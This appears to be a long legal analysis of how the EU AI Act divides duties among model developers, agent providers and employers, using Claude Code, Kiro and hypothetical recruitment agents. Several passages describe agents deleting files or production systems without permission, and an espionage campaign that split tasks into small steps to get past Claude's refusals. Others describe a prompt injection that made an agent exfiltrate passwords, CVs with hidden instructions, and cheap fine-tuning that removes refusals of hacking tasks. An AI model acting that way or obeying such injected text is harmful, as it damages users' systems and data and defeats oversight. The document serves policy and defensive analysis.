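The duties discussed so far attach to the agent. Those in Articles 53 and 55 attach to the model, and they apply only if someone has placed that model on the EU market. A developer that kept its model to itself and sold only an agent could have tried to avoid these duties by arguing that only the agent was on the market.

Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available, the model also counts as being on the market, so the developer owes the duties for models as well as those for systems. Recitals explain a law and cannot create duties on their own, but the Act's definition of a downstream provider supports this reading because it includes companies that use their own models.

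The recital makes an exception for a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover the most capable models, because models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties under the recital.

Anthropic also sells access to Claude separately, so the model would be on the market even without Claude Code. Here, the recital mainly confirms that combining the model and the agent in one product does not merge the two sets of duties or cancel any of them. Amazon does not become the provider of Claude by building Kiro on it. But Amazon also develops its own Nova models, and it would be in Anthropic's position if it ran Kiro on one of them.

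The table shows who owes each duty when both agents run on Claude.

| Duty | Claude Code | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among the provider's staff (Article 4) | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Avoid prohibited practices when selling the agent (Article 5) | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Mark synthetic text and make it detectable (Article 50(2)) | Anthropic | Amazon |
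| Keep technical documentation on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content (Article 53) | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Inform the company that builds the agent about the model (Article 53) | Anthropic, which is also the recipient | Anthropic, for Amazon |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model (Article 55) | Anthropic | Anthropic |
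| Monitor the model as part of this agent (Code of Practice) | Anthropic | No one; Anthropic chooses how to monitor the model |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III) | No one | No one |

### What actually differs

Only the monitoring row contains a duty that applies to just one of the two agents. That duty comes from the Code of Practice, and Article 55 does not state it explicitly. Amazon has also signed the Code, but the duty does not apply to Kiro when it runs on another company's model.

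The remaining duties differ in who bears them. Anthropic is responsible for everything in Claude Code, whereas Amazon is responsible for Kiro as a product and Anthropic for the model inside it. Most of Anthropic's burden comes from offering Claude, and it would still have the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it withdrew Claude Code. Since Claude was already on the market, selling Claude Code added only the duties under Articles 4, 5 and 50 that Amazon also has for Kiro, plus the monitoring.

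When two companies share responsibility for an agent, it can be harder to establish why something went wrong. If Claude Code deletes a customer's files, Anthropic cannot blame another company for the model or the scaffolding. If Kiro does, Amazon can blame Anthropic's model, and Anthropic can blame the permissions Kiro gave it. Both explanations may be partly true, and a regulator would need information from both companies to tell.

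A company's access to that information depends largely on where the model runs and does not always match its legal role. Amazon supplies Claude through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and has stated in its documentation that model developers cannot see customers' prompts and outputs there. If Kiro's traffic goes through Bedrock, Amazon may be able to reconstruct what the agent did while Anthropic sees little or nothing. Companies can also run Claude Code through Bedrock, in which case Anthropic can see much less of what its own agent does. Some of the record may exist only on the programmer's computer.

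Only Anthropic can retrain Claude if it keeps deleting files without permission. Amazon can change Kiro's instructions, restrict its tools, require approval for certain commands or switch to another model. These measures can still be very effective, since an agent without the access rights to delete a production environment cannot delete it, whatever commands the model generates.

The Act requires Anthropic to give Amazon information, but for an ordinary coding agent it does not require Amazon to give any back. If the Kiro outage had counted as a serious incident and Claude was the model involved, Anthropic would have had a duty to track and report it. Amazon, which had the records, would have had no duty under the Act to tell Anthropic. A contract could close this gap, and so could a request from the AI Office once it heard about the incident.

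### Who has to prevent malicious use?

The division of duties matters most when someone sets out to do harm. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticize the Act for leaving misuse to model providers and only cybersecurity to agent providers. They base this criticism on the legal analysis in their longer paper with Kolt.

At the model level, the developer's duties under Article 55 cover misuse on a systemic scale and theft of the model, because a thief could remove its safeguards. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the duties further down the chain address more traditional security problems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and it lists attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues find this list a poor match for cases where someone steers an agent through harmless-looking steps towards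 a harmful result. Deployers of high-risk systems mainly have to follow the instructions for use.

Their analysis assumes an agent that is high-risk and runs on a model with systemic risk. Claude Code and Kiro run on such a model but are not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to them. The gap is therefore wider for these two agents than the analysis suggests. As the provider of Kiro, Amazon has no general cybersecurity duty under the AI Act, though it may have one under the Cyber Resilience Act or other laws.

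In other respects, the short version of the argument is overstated. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the longer paper acknowledges. And since 2 December 2026, one duty to prevent misuse has applied to providers of any system. Under the new Article 5(1a), the bans on sexual imagery and child abuse material also cover a system whose provider never intended that use, if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

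This rule will seldom matter for an agent whose output is code, but it weakens any claim that the Act's structure prevents lawmakers from giving system providers such a duty. They wrote one in 2026 for a particular harm and did not extend it to cyberattacks.

#### An attacker who uses the agent

Gardhouse and colleagues mention a spying campaign in which a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, used agents built on Claude. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and reported that the attackers had used Claude Code, split the work into small tasks and pretended to be doing legitimate security testing.

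Suppose another group tries the same with Kiro. Anthropic's duty to reduce the risk of serious cyberattacks covers Claude in both products. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, it should refuse in Kiro as well. This is the best reply to the argument about a gap. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are better handled in the model than by many agent providers building overlapping safeguards. A start-up with five employees, for example, is unlikely to be better than Anthropic at recognising an attack on a power company.

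The reply works less well against the method these attackers used. A refusal depends on the model recognising harm in what it is shown, and each small task may look innocent. Detecting the campaign may require comparing many sessions and noticing that one customer is scanning the networks of dozens of organisations. Anthropic could do this for Claude Code when it runs the model itself. For Kiro, Amazon may be the only company that can see all the sessions, and the AI Act does not require it to compare them.

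Amazon has other reasons to look, including its reputation, its own security and any conditions Anthropic attaches to the use of Claude, and it has a large security staff. The gap is more worrying for a small provider that has neither the staff nor much to lose. If Anthropic could not make the risk acceptable while such companies had access to Claude, Article 55 would require it to impose conditions on them or restrict their access. The law therefore applies to these agents only through Anthropic's obligations, and only for systemic risks.

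#### An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent

In the other kind of misuse, the user is the victim. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an attack on Google's coding agent Antigravity in which a web page contained hidden instructions. The agent read the page, followed the instructions, and sent the user's passwords and code to the attacker. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

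Claude Code and Kiro both read web pages and other people's code, which can contain malicious instructions. Anthropic can train Claude to ignore these instructions, which would protect the users of both agents. But no training stops every attack, and further safeguards are up to the agent's provider. It can keep passwords out of the agent's reach, block connections to unknown servers or ask the user before any data leaves the computer. According to Nannini and colleagues, one of the main cybersecurity challenges for agents is keeping their privileges to a minimum through controls outside the model.

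Article 55 may not help here, even for Claude Code, because the theft of one programmer's passwords is not a systemic risk. Anthropic would have to act under that article if the weakness allowed attackers to take over agents on a very large scale. Below that scale, the AI Act requires no more of Anthropic for Claude Code than of Amazon for Kiro. Gardhouse and Oueslati are right that there is a gap, but for everyday hijacking it affects both agents equally. Anthropic does have a practical advantage, because it can change the model and the agent together.

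### Sharing the work along the chain

The Future Society's earlier report *Ahead of the Curve* (Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, June 2025) suggests how to fill such gaps. It groups the measures for governing agents into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment, and human oversight. In its proposal, the model provider builds the basic tools, the system provider adapts them to its product, and the deployer applies them in daily use. Nannini and colleagues cite its warning that the technical standards in preparation would probably not fully cover the risks from agents.

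The next table applies this division to Kiro and compares it with the law for a coding agent that is not high-risk. For Claude Code, Anthropic would do the work of both the model provider and the agent provider.

| Area | Who would do what | What the AI Act already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic tests what Claude can do with a terminal. Amazon tests Kiro with its real tools. The employer considers what Kiro could damage in its own systems. | Anthropic's part, for systemic risks |
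| Transparency tools | Anthropic documents the model. Amazon builds notices, marks and activity logs. The employer keeps the logs and reads them. | Anthropic's documentation and Amazon's notices and marks, but no activity logs |
| Technical controls | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous tasks. Amazon blocks risky commands and provides a way to stop the agent. The employer limits its permissions. | Anthropic's part, for systemic risks and with a choice of methods |
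| Human oversight | Anthropic makes Claude reliable at stopping when told. Amazon designs the approval steps. The employer decides who gives approval. | Anthropic's part, where loss of control could become a systemic risk |

The Act regulates the model provider most fully. It gives the agent's provider duties under only one heading, and it requires almost nothing of the employer beyond training staff and obeying the prohibitions. If these agents were high-risk, Chapter III would add duties on risk management, logging and human oversight.

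The guidelines on Article 50 suggest measures close to some of the missing ones but do not require them. The European Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic credentials, such as those from the EU's digital identity wallets, but it asks for verifiable identification only "to the extent feasible". It also expects an agent to identify itself as AI when it seeks authorisation. Article 50 does not require the agent to seek authorisation, however, so Kiro could delete a database without asking anyone and still comply with the transparency rules.

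The scheme gives each task to a company that can carry it out, since Anthropic cannot know which of an employer's servers are critical and the employer cannot retrain Claude. But a small agent provider would have to build and maintain controls that the law does not currently require, even if its product did little more than tidy up code. A sensible version would tie the measures to what the agent can do. An agent with access to live servers would need a log and an approval step, while one confined to a test environment would not.

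Anthropic could introduce much of this without new legislation by making such controls a condition of access to Claude. Amazon would then have a contractual duty to Anthropic to apply them, but a regulator could not enforce that duty under the AI Act.

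## A recruitment agent built on another company's model

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. A recruitment agent must therefore meet the requirements of Chapter III.

Suppose Company B, which sold the refund agent, now sells a recruitment agent built on Company A's model. B uses the model unchanged through A's API. The agent reads the applications an employer receives, extracts each person's education and work history, scores every applicant and sends a recruiter a ranked shortlist. B is the provider of this high-risk system, and the employer is the deployer.

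Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk class, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converted CVs into a common format might qualify. B's agent does not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their work history is clearly profiling. The agent is still high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

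Chapter III will apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027. The amendment that postponed the date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. An agent already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. However, the newsletter datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

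### The provider's duties under Articles 9 to 17

The table follows the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version. The right-hand column gives examples of what each duty could mean for B.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for ways the agent could reject people unfairly, and reduce them |
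| 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias and gaps | Test on CVs that resemble those of real applicants |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Describe how the agent calculates a score and what the model contributes |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Record each score and the version of the model that produced it |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | State which languages, jobs and CV formats B has tested |
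| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let recruiters inspect and reverse rejections |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep scores stable and resist CVs that contain hidden instructions |
| 16 | Complete the formal steps, including a conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | Assess the agent against the requirements before selling it |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Set procedures for testing, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents |

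For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. B must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. Small companies can use a simplified documentation form and a quality system that fits their size, but they must still provide the required level of protection.

Complying still takes considerable work. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on documentation into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions to help a provider meet them.

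Their questions on Article 10 concern testing data, because the provider in their example does no training. Article 10(6) supports this approach, but authorities may not accept it. Article 10(1) sets quality criteria for systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", and a language model is a product of training, whoever trained it. On a stricter reading, B would be responsible for training data it has never seen.

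Testing for bias is also difficult because B may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is specially protected data, to find out whether the agent treats ethnic groups differently. The new Article 4a exceptionally allows B to use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, but B must not let other parties access it. B could keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers and send only the CVs to A's API. This would only partly solve the problem, because a CV can itself reveal someone's ethnic background.

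### Three duties that depend on knowing the model

#### Risk management

Under Article 9, B must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat this process as it learns from experience, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

The main risk is discrimination. The model might, for example, give lower scores to people who took parental leave or who write in a second language. B cannot search A's training data for the cause, but it can test for discrimination by giving the agent pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, such as a name or a gap in employment. B must set its metrics and thresholds before the test and finish testing before release.

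Knowing what to test is harder. If A has already found that its model underrates people with foreign degrees, B could start from that result. Without that result, B has to come up with the idea to test for this bias on its own.

Article 9(3) limits B's responsibility to risks B can reasonably reduce through the design or development of the agent, or by giving users adequate technical information. B must consider designs that avoid the weaknesses of A's model, but it does not have to repair the model itself. For example, B could remove names before scoring, or use the model only to extract qualifications and then calculate the score with a fixed formula. If such a design would prevent the discrimination, B can hardly dismiss the problem as a fault in A's model.

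#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires B to build the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its results, override them and stop the agent. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the agent sends the recruiter 20 names with scores. The recruiter can question those scores but may never look at the other 980 applications. B could, without A's help, have the agent flag borderline cases and add a random sample of rejected applicants to the list.

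Explaining a score is harder. The agent can write a plausible reason for giving someone 61 out of 100, but that reason may not reflect how the language model reached the number. Punzi and colleagues list more forms of evidence for open models, including methods that estimate how much each part of a CV influenced the result. With a closed model, B can change one qualification at a time and observe the score. The employer also needs an explanation, because Article 86 gives rejected applicants a right to learn what role the AI system played in certain decisions.

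Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. Their objection is weaker for an agent that only produces a shortlist than for one that also rejects candidates and sends the rejection letters.

#### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and B must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how B measured it. For a ranking of applicants, B first has to decide what counts as a correct answer. It could compare the agent's ranking with that of experienced recruiters, but the agent would then also score well for copying their prejudices. Applicants' later performance at work is a better measure in some ways, but nobody can observe it for those the employer turned down.

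Robustness is easier to define. The same CV should receive roughly the same score on two different days, and a change of font should not affect the score. An applicant should not be able to reach the top of the list by hiding an instruction to the model in white text. B can filter documents for hidden instructions, but how A trained the model also affects how well it resists them.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy, consistency and robustness capture whether an agent does its job reliably, although they think robustness comes closest. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but lost more than $1,000 when the Wall Street Journal tried it. B's agent could similarly work well for one employer and badly for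 the next.

B's test results can also become out of date if A replaces the model version behind its API, even if B changes nothing. An unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. B therefore needs either a fixed version of the model or enough notice to repeat its tests.

### What information can B demand from A?

The documentation that A owes B under Article 53(1)(b) must enable B to understand the model and comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

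- the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date, methods of distribution and licence;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software, and what a company needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how A curated it.

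The list does not include test results. A could supply every item without telling B how the model treats different groups of applicants, or when the next version will replace the current one. B can argue that the annex is only a minimum, and that A must provide whatever else B needs to comply. But A may protect its trade secrets, and it cannot anticipate every customer's needs.

B can get somewhat more information if the model provider has signed the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to providing further information on request, normally within 14 days, if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model or meet its own obligations. The two companies could still disagree about what information is necessary.

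B's other route is a written agreement under Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendment rewrote this paragraph, and the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expressly includes suppliers of an "AI model". Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

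A good agreement could cover most of what Annex XII leaves out. B might ask for the results of A's bias tests, six months' notice before A retires a version, and a contact for reporting faults. But the article does not set minimum terms or provide for cases where the two companies cannot agree. A large employer's software supplier may be able to negotiate, but a start-up that signs up for the API online will probably have to accept A's standard terms. If those terms forbid use in recruitment, the start-up needs a different model.

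### What the recruitment study finds missing

The study by Punzi and colleagues, published in November 2026, brought academic researchers together with compliance staff and software developers at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank where six of the study's fifteen authors work. The group first agreed on terms and a scenario, in which a language model from another company helps to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The researchers and the bank's teams then turned the legal requirements into questions through repeated exchanges. Finally, the group compared the information needed to answer those questions with what the Act and the Code require a model provider to disclose.

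The main gap it finds is between two annexes. Annex XI requires detailed documentation of the model, including training methods and the reasons for key design choices, but A has to give this only to the AI Office and national authorities. B receives the more general information in Annex XII, even though B has to demonstrate compliance. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Code largely keeps this division.

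Contracts could help, but the AI Office had not yet published the voluntary model terms that Article 25(4) allows it to develop. The study points to existing clauses for public procurement and to samples from the Society for Computers and Law. It also recommends that model providers state clearly whether and under what conditions their model is suitable for high-risk systems. Such a statement might be more useful to B than a description of the model's architecture.

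The study analyses an abstract system and does not report a test of its questions on a finished product. It leaves that test, and the involvement of applicants and civil society groups, to later research. It also does not record what happened when a provider asked a model developer for more information, so it shows what the rules fail to guarantee but does not establish which information developers refuse to share. One of its questions refers to Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment replaced with Article 4a.

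Access to the Annex XI documentation would probably solve less than the study suggests. Knowing how A trained the model would not tell B whether the agent ranks older applicants fairly for a particular job. B can measure this without that information, and Punzi and colleagues themselves list suitable evidence, such as comparisons between demographic groups and tests that remove one feature of a CV at a time. B cannot find out on its own what A knows about past failures or what changes A plans to make. Neither annex clearly requires A to share its plans, so whether B learns of them depends on the contract.

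Information flows from the employer back to B more freely than it would for a coding agent. Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the recruitment agent, tell B about serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed. The Act does not extend this reporting to A unless the incident also concerns systemic risk. B should therefore make sure its agreement with A provides for reports in both directions.

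### Turning a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool

Now suppose A sells a finished office agent. An employer might set it up to rank applicants, or a software firm might add recruitment templates and sell the result to employers. In both cases, someone other than A has given the agent its high-risk purpose.

Under Article 25(1)(c), which expressly covers general-purpose systems, this change of purpose can make that company the provider. The employer or software firm then has all of a provider's duties under Article 16, including the conformity assessment. This is a heavy burden for an employer that only wrote a page of instructions. It is unclear whether a single manager who pastes in some CVs has "modified" the agent's purpose or just used it in a way that A did not intend. The Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 will have to address this.

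Under Article 25(2), A is no longer the provider of that specific system. It remains the provider of the office agent it sells to everyone else, and of the model inside it. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendment added a list of what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
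- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is much closer to what B wanted for its own recruitment agent. A company that converts A's finished agent can have a statutory right to information about failures, but a company that builds its own agent on A's model can rely only on Annex XII, a general standard and whatever it can negotiate. Trade secrets remain protected in both cases.

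A can avoid the duty to cooperate, however, by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Lawmakers probably meant this exception to remove only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, because it ends by relieving A of those duties. Read literally, though, it removes the whole of Article 25(2), including the sentence that ends A's role as provider. The employer would still become the provider under Article 25(1), but without any right to A's help.

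The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a company that sells an agent for booking travel should not have to support every customer that wants to use it for hiring. But it also leaves the new provider with the least help when the original provider has warned against the use, and the new provider may have the most to find out in those cases.

### When does a disclaimer fail?

Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the original system was not already high-risk. Whether a general-purpose agent was already high-risk depends on how A presented it. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5).

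The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use, and therefore its intended purpose. On this view, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank CVs may become the provider. But under Article 3(12), the provider first defines the intended purpose, and the user can only change it later under Article 25.

The draft guidelines also start with the provider, so the agent may still be classed as high-risk if A's advertising contradicts its disclaimer, or if A describes the agent so broadly that high-risk uses remain open. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

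Combined with Article 25, the draft would produce roughly the following results when an employer uses A's agent to rank applicants.

| How A presents the agent | Probable provider of the recruitment system | What A owes |
|---|---|---|
| The terms forbid recruitment, but the advertising promotes it | A | The full duties of a high-risk provider |
| For any office task, with no mention of high-risk uses | A | The full duties of a high-risk provider |
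| For office tasks, with recruitment and other high-risk uses consistently excluded | The employer | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| For booking travel, with no mention of changes to its purpose | The employer | Documents, known limitations and technical access under Article 25(2) |

The second row is the least certain because it depends on how far the Commission takes its reading and whether the courts accept it. If the courts do, the new list in Article 25(2) will matter less than it first appears, because general agents would either be high-risk from the start or come with an exclusion that also frees A from cooperating. The list would mainly help companies that convert narrower products, or that put their own name on a high-risk system and so take over as its provider.

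The draft gives A a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere. Applicants could benefit if this led employers to buy dedicated products that someone had assessed, but they would gain little if employers kept using the general agent and A did nothing about it. A's exclusion would be more convincing if the agent also declined requests to rank candidates, though a determined employer could disguise the task.

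These results may still change because no final version of the guidelines appears to have been published by early December 2026. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, and the European Commission's help desk checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to "draft Guidelines" in September. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft also covers complex and agentic systems.

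### The model developer's own recruitment agent

Finally, suppose A sells a recruitment agent identical to B's. Chapter III applies to A's agent as it does to B's, and A also has its duties for the model. A different authority may supervise A's agent, though.

Most of the information problems disappear. A has the detailed documentation on its model, the results of its own tests and a record of earlier failures. It can learn when a new version is coming without an agreement with another company, and it can keep the old one running until the recruitment team has finished testing. If the model gives unfair scores, A can retrain it as well as redesign the agent. Bias tests with sensitive data are also simpler when the data never has to leave the company.

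A still faces the difficulties that come from the task itself. It has no better definition of the best applicant than B does. It may have better tools for studying how the model reached a score, but it still cannot fully explain why one applicant scored 61 and another 64. Recruiters can trust A's shortlist too readily, and applicants can hide instructions in their CVs. A also has to test the agent on the kinds of job and applicant it is meant for, because general tests of the model do not cover them.

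The data requirements may even be heavier for A. B can argue that Article 10 covers only its testing data because it trained nothing. A would find that argument much harder to make because it trained the model, and it may have to show that its training data was suitable for a recruitment system. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, that could be one of the hardest requirements in Chapter III to meet.

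B can also run the same bias tests on models from several developers and build its agent on the one that treats applicants most fairly, which A may not want to do.

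## A customer that fine-tunes the model inside its agent

B's recruitment agent ran on A's model as A supplied it. Some agent builders instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past support tickets or records of successful coding sessions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. If B changes A's model enough, B becomes a model provider as well as an agent provider.

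Under Recital 97, a company can turn one model into another by modifying it, but the Act does not specify how large the change must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

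Like the Commission's other guidelines on the Act, these are not binding. The Commission plans to review them as the technology develops, but it does not appear to have revised the test so far. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date as 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text.

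### Two fine-tuning runs

Suppose A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The Act would then presume that the model has systemic risk, and the one-third threshold would be 10^25 operations.

B first fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations, about 0.3% of the original training. Even this would take about 45 days on 64 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed. B then considers a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 40% of the original training. To finish that in 45 days, it would need 7,680 of the same chips.

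| | B uses 10^23 operations | B uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original training | 0.3% | 40% |
| B's role | Provider of the agent | Provider of the agent and of the modified model |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | No duty | For the modification and its data |
| Notifying the Commission (Article 52) | No duty | Within two weeks |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | No duty | For the modified model |

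B must count the computation used for more than the final training run. Companies often have agents attempt many tasks, then train them on the best attempts. Under the guidelines, B must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discards, so the failed attempts probably count too. B can leave out safety tests, abandoned experiments and the training of separate models that score the agent's work. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the estimate for a run close to the threshold could fall on either side of it.

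The test also assumes that B modified the model. If B uploads examples to A's fine-tuning service, and A trains the model and keeps the weights, the Commission might regard A as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### When B doesn't know the original figure

A may keep its training computation secret. If B cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

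The fallback doesn't change the result for either of B's runs, but it would for a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the fallback mark even though it is only 17% of what A used. The effect is greater for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold. If A had trained such a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, the fallback would lower B's mark by a factor of 60.

A customer can therefore become a model provider because the developer did not disclose how much compute it used to train the model. Annex XII does not require A to give B this figure, but B can try to estimate it. For many large language models, the guidelines accept a rough formula: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Annex XII entitles B to the number of parameters, but it is unclear whether it also entitles B to the number of tokens.

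### What B owes, and why the duties are limited

After the smaller run, B has no duties for the model but still has its duties for the agent. If the agent is for recruitment, fine-tuning makes B's Article 10 duty heavier. B now has training data of its own, so it can no longer argue that the article covers only its testing data.

After the larger run, B must document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If B is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there. B doesn't have to document A's original training, because Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. B can, for example, add its changes to A's existing documentation. The limit makes sense because A has already had to document the original model, and B doesn't have the records to do it again.

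Because A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too. B must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the computation threshold, and it may know this as early as when it reserves the chips. The notice includes B's estimate of the computation and how B arrived at it.

It is less clear whether the limit in Recital 109 also applies to the systemic-risk duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law-firm summary, describes a modifier's obligations as limited to the modification and makes no exception for these duties. The guidelines spell out the limit only for documentation, copyright and the training summary. They require the modifier of a model with systemic risk to comply with the systemic-risk duties, but do not repeat the limit there. In practice, B could hardly test its change in isolation, because a model's ability to break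 into a bank's network depends on everything it has learned. B could perhaps rely on A's results for risks that the fine-tuning does not affect.

### Can prompts and tools modify a model?

B can also change what its agent does without modifying the weights. It could rewrite the instructions, connect a payment tool, add memory or let the agent work on each task for hours instead of minutes. Any of these might improve the agent more than a small fine-tuning run would.

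The guidelines do not define what counts as part of a model. They describe fine-tuning as "one way" of modifying a model, which allows for others, although their reasoning concerns only training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. A system adds an interface and any other components, such as memory stores, planning modules and tools.

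Under this definition, prompts, document databases and tools belong to the system, so B does not modify A's model by changing them. Running the model for longer doesn't modify it either, because the weights stay the same. Adding a small adapter does modify the model, even though its original weights don't change. An adapter is a set of extra trained parameters attached to a model, and Sun and colleagues treat it as part of the model because the adapter has no use on its own. Filters are a borderline case, since some contain trained parameters and others are simple rules.

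The proposal has no legal force, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it settles when a change is large enough to create a new model. But it addresses a question that must be settled first, and the Commission could adopt it by updating its guidelines. It also fits how some companies already read the Act. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT firm that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own name. The firm changed only the prompts and added document retrieval, and concluded that it was not a model provider. The Swiss company Unique AI, which offers a platform for building agents for banks and insurers, took legal advice and reached the same conclusion about its own prompts and retrieval.

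Under the Code of Practice, A may have to reassess its model because of a new tool. Under the guidelines, B does not modify the model by giving its agent the same tool. These positions are compatible because the Code determines what A must assess, while the guidelines determine whether B becomes a model provider.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the Act's threshold, which is based on training computation, attaches no obligation to the computation a model uses while it is working. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy run-time computation as one of four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold. The Commission could designate such a model as one with systemic risk, but the new duties would fall on A, even if B's long-running agent had revealed the danger.

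### Cheap changes that alter an agent's behaviour

The amount of computation used is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes an agent's risks. With far less than 0.3% of the computation used in the original training, a company could train a model on a small set of examples to stop refusing hacking tasks or to spend money without asking. Another company could use 40% to teach the model Finnish tax law without making it more dangerous.

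Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, object that the threshold can miss changes of the first kind that take little computation. They report that participants in the public consultation raised the same problem and that the AI Office acknowledged it. They also point out that many companies would struggle to measure the computation.

The counterargument is that a clear numerical threshold protects small firms. In its general FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission argues that the high threshold lets the "vast majority" of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. A firm with five employees can usually tell at once that it is nowhere near a third. Sun and colleagues mention an alternative, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, that would measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. The firm might then have to run evaluations just to find out whether it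 had any duties.

This reply is convincing for most small firms, but it matters less for models without systemic risk. A company that modified one would mainly have to keep records of its changes and training data, which it probably needs anyway. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold spares the firm the much heavier duties in Article 55, but a cheap change to such a model could also do the most damage.

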